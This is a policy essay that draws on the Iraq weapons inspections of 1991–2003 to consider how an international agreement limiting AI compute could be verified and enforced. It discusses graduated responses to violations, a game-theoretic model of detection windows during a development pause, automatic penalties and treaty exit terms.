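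In October 1997 the Council threatened to restrict Iraqi officials' travel, but France, Russia and China abstained. Clinton maintained in a letter (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997) that no member questioned the existing sanctions, and that the only serious debate was over when and how to add more. That November, Democracy Now! (1997) reported that France and Russia also opposed American military action. Both had commercial interests in Iraq, but there was a humanitarian objection too. Infoplease's *Iraq Crisis* notes that several countries blamed American inflexibility over sanctions for the suffering of Iraqi civilians, while Washington blamed Saddam.

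The Council was still able to condemn Iraq unanimously on 5 November 1998 and demand that it resume full cooperation (Clinton, 1998, *Statement on Iraq's Noncompliance With United Nations Resolutions*), but its members could not agree on what to do if Iraq refused. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully. The Council was discussing his report the next day when American and British forces began bombing Iraq.

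The strikes lasted four days, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. Iraq had been restricting their work for months, so the system was already working poorly. But the strikes ended the monitoring by staff and cameras that had been limiting Iraq's missile work, and foreign governments lost their best source of information about Iraq's weapons.

When the Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, it offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation. Suspending sanctions is easier than ending them permanently because the Council can reverse a suspension. But France, Russia and China abstained again, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors. The same resolution removed the limit on Iraq's oil exports under the UN's humanitarian programme, so Iraq got part of the reward without cooperating.

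### The argument over more months in 2003

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Its members disagreed about whether force would require a second decision. On 7 March 2003 Blix told them that completing the main remaining disarmament tasks would take months, even if Iraq cooperated actively. France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue, with a progress report after 120 days. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a deadline of 17 March, then abandoned their draft resolution when they could not get it through the Council.

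There were good reasons to wait. Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles and had named people who could describe the secret destruction of its chemical weapons. The inspectors' presence also limited what it could build. But Iraq was cooperating largely because an army was waiting in Kuwait, and the United States could not keep it there indefinitely. And more time would not have brought back destroyed records.

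Those who wanted to give inspectors more months did not specify what result would justify force, and Washington did not specify what result would make it call off the invasion. Britain proposed six tests for Iraq on 12 March, but by then it was too late to win agreement. An AI agreement that allows more time for an investigation should state what evidence inspectors will seek and what each side will do if the inspectors cannot find it.

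### Separating facts, judgements and responses

An AI agreement should separate three jobs that the dispute combined: establishing the facts, judging whether they amount to a violation, and choosing a response. In Iraq, the inspectors were responsible for establishing the facts and the Security Council for judging them. But the United States chose its response to Saddam's government in 1991, before inspectors had reported any facts, and in 1998 it started bombing before the Council had finished considering Butler's report.

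According to the Washington Institute's report, the resolution creating UNMOVIC also gave the Council a much larger part in managing it, and shifted the emphasis from controlling Iraq to supervising the inspectors' chairman. Closer supervision could reassure governments that had distrusted UNSCOM, but it gave them more opportunities to influence the investigation.

An AI inspectorate could report what it measured, how confident it is, and which innocent explanations remain. A separate panel could then say whether the evidence shows a breach of a particular rule, and the governments would decide how to respond. The United States and China would probably not accept binding rulings from a panel, but a prompt written opinion would make it harder for either to present a political decision as a technical finding.

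Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification equipment that can also enforce a rule, such as by disabling chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one state from shutting down another's data centres on a pretext, but a suspected violator could block the action if it were one of those parties. The approval rule should therefore apply only to interference with another state's chips, and each state should remain free to stop following the agreement's limits itself under agreed conditions.

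### Options when the evidence is ambiguous

Most findings will not justify anything so drastic. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, in roughly ascending order of severity:

- Ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts who can deal with misunderstandings promptly.
- Investigate the particular site, company or employees more intensively, for example by checking a larger random sample of the computing work.
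- Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. Tests that usually report only whether a rule was broken could reveal more detail, and more people could examine the operator's records, starting with its own employees.
- Demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.
- Impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

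A precautionary shutdown would stop a violation only at data centres the inspectors know about, and it could be very expensive. If the suspected project is in a hidden building, shutting down declared sites would mainly hurt legitimate users.

Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from dividing one large violation into many doubtful ones. Suppose ten incidents each seem 30 per cent likely to be deliberate. If other states respond only when they are nearly certain, they will respond to none of these. If each incident brings 30 per cent of the full penalty, the ten together bring three full penalties. But a careless state would be penalised as heavily as one that cheated, so this approach suits minor penalties better than severe ones.

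Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. They add that other states could presume the refusal indicates a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The Iraq case makes the procedural rule look much safer than this presumption, because a state that obstructs inspectors may have nothing left to hide.

### How much time a response can take

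Each of these steps takes time, and a secret AI project could continue while governments talk. The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. Their compute still doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more compute and needs less time to catch up with the leader's frozen programme. The leader has that long to respond, minus any time it needs to restart its own programme.

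In the model, monitors find a secret advance at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and never raise a false alarm. If they find it in time, the other country restarts development and both end up in a race. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1.0 for a race. Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*)

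where *w* is the response window in months and *e*^(−*mw*) is the chance that monitors find nothing within it. This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which means at least a 32 per cent chance of timely detection.

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers the value of the pause to each country from 2.5 to 2.5 − 27*m*. A country will accept monitoring only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race, which is worth 1.0. The countries will therefore accept at most about 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate they need a response window of at least 6.9 months.

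| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the model, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the benefit of pausing rather than racing. If the leader needs one month to restart, the limit falls to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the pause will end before a cheater could catch up, so this date doesn't mean that cooperation would fail. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

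These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and assumed that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive. Gan also treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive, although in the same example the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after the pause ends. The general mechanism depends less on these choices. If compute grows during a pause, a secret project can catch up faster. An agreement that also stopped the growth of each side's compute would remove this cause of the shrinking window.

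The model is less reassuring about closely matched rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. Deterrence also leaves a lot of risk, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time at the 32 per cent detection rate. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for.

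### Four years without an admission

Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme in April 1991 and admitted it in July 1995, under the most intrusive inspections anyone had yet attempted. That delay of about 50 months is much longer than any of these windows. If an AI inspectorate took 50 months on average to find a secret project, and was equally likely to find it in any month that it remained hidden, it would have a 21 per cent chance of finding it within 12 months and 11 per cent within 5.74 months. Both are below the 32 per cent that Gan's example requires.

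The 50 months come from one case, so they are not an average, and they measure how long Iraq took to confess. Inspectors already suspected Al Hakam in September 1991, and they published strong evidence about the growth media in April 1995. They were also mostly looking for the remains of work Iraq had done before they arrived. A large training run, by contrast, would be under way while inspectors were watching, and might leave fresh evidence in power records and chip logs.

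The comparison shows that wide access does not guarantee a quick or complete answer. Governments that wait for a confession or conclusive proof could easily wait too long. In Iraq, the delay was tolerable partly because sanctions were already in force and monitoring made new production harder. An AI agreement would need similar protection during an investigation, such as closer monitoring of the chips that a suspected project could use.

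### A graduated response for AI

An AI agreement could start with inexpensive steps and reserve the most damaging ones for stronger evidence or continued refusal.

| Step | When to take it | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Inspectors find an anomaly or a missing record | The operator secures all related records and the government explains | Inspectors confirm the explanation |
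| Inspection | The explanation is late or does not fit the evidence | Inspectors examine the site, staff and records | They report what they found and what remains uncertain |
| Suspension of reciprocal limits | The panel finds a serious breach, or the state refuses inspection | The other side may exceed its own limit by a stated amount | Inspectors confirm that the breach has ended |
| Sanctions | The breach continues | Governments restrict trade, chips or computing services | The state meets conditions written in advance |

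The agreement would need a deadline for each step. If clarification took two weeks, inspection four and the decision two, the response would take about two months. In Gan's example, a delay of that length would shorten the period of supportable cooperation by eight months. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can detect violations faster by checking more often, at roughly proportional cost, but saving a few hours helps little if officials then deliberate for weeks.

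A government can suspend reciprocal limits without the Security Council's permission, but doing so recreates some of the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of a scenario in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader at first prefers staying paused to restarting. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A threat of limited suspension might therefore be more believable than a threat to abandon every limit at once.

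The United States and China could both veto UN sanctions against themselves, so any sanctions would have to come from individual governments. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which leaves it less to threaten. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans. If the United States eased its restrictions in return for compliance, it could threaten to restore them after a violation. It would also have to lift the penalty once the other side had complied, and not repeat its mistake with Iraq of keeping sanctions in place for unrelated reasons.

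### The case for and against automatic steps

Automatic responses would make this promise more credible. If a refused inspection always led to the same suspension, neither side could excuse an ally or add a new condition afterwards. Ending the embargo on Iraq required a Security Council vote, which any permanent member could veto. If the Council had instead needed to renew the embargo regularly, any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing renewal. What happens by default when members disagree can therefore matter as much as the formal conditions.

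Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement used this idea. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China disputed that this was legal, which shows that political disagreement can continue even when sanctions return automatically.

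False alarms are a more serious objection to automatic penalties. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks, of which 10 concern real violations. Their test detects nine of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, or about 20. Only nine of the 29 alarms would be genuine, so about two-thirds of automatic penalties would punish an innocent state.

It makes sense to automate the steps that preserve evidence and are easy to reverse. An anomaly could require an operator to keep its records and answer questions, and inadequate answers could trigger an inspection. Suspending limits should require a judgement about the evidence, with a short deadline. Ending a penalty could be more automatic than imposing one. If inspectors confirmed that a state had met the written conditions, the penalty would end unless the panel found a specific error within, say, 30 days.

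### Agreeing how the restrictions will end

Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, returned to the question of an acceptable outcome during the war with Iran. He expects that war to end with a political agreement and intrusive weapons inspections. He stresses that Iraq's inspections were coercive disarmament under a ceasefire, not arms control, and that military action could resume if Iraq did not comply. He doubts that the Security Council would create such a system again. He thinks it equally unlikely that the IAEA would get special coercive powers, because some of the countries it answers to have vetoes, and he finds it hard to imagine the United States running inspections alone.

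Duelfer urges governments to consider now what they will accept later, but offers no specific plan. He also warns that war can destroy or scatter the records and equipment inspectors need. This is a practical argument against bombing a suspected AI data centre, because it might then be impossible to establish what the centre had been doing. The rest of the Iraq example applies only partly to AI, since neither the United States nor China would be negotiating as a defeated state.

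Every party to a voluntary agreement has to accept from the start how the restrictions will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and finds that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The treaties mainly specify how a dissatisfied state can leave. The United States used a withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise it.

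Finke proposes a five-year limit on the compute used for training. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Under Resolution 687, Iraq's oil embargo continued until the Security Council agreed to end it, whereas Finke's limit would expire unless the parties agreed to extend it. Expiry by default protects states from endless restrictions, but it also lets a state that wants to resume development end the limit by refusing to agree. Companies that expect the limit to expire could also use the time to prepare for a race.

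A state could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a leading data centre. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. The event Finke mainly has in mind is a country outside the agreement starting to catch up, and Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

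The agreement should keep both its limits and its inspectors in place until a withdrawing state's notice period ends. Otherwise, the state could begin a prohibited training run on the day it announced its withdrawal, and the others would already have lost their monitoring. Inspectors should also stay when one side suspends its limits in response to a violation, since they will have to confirm that the violation has ended.
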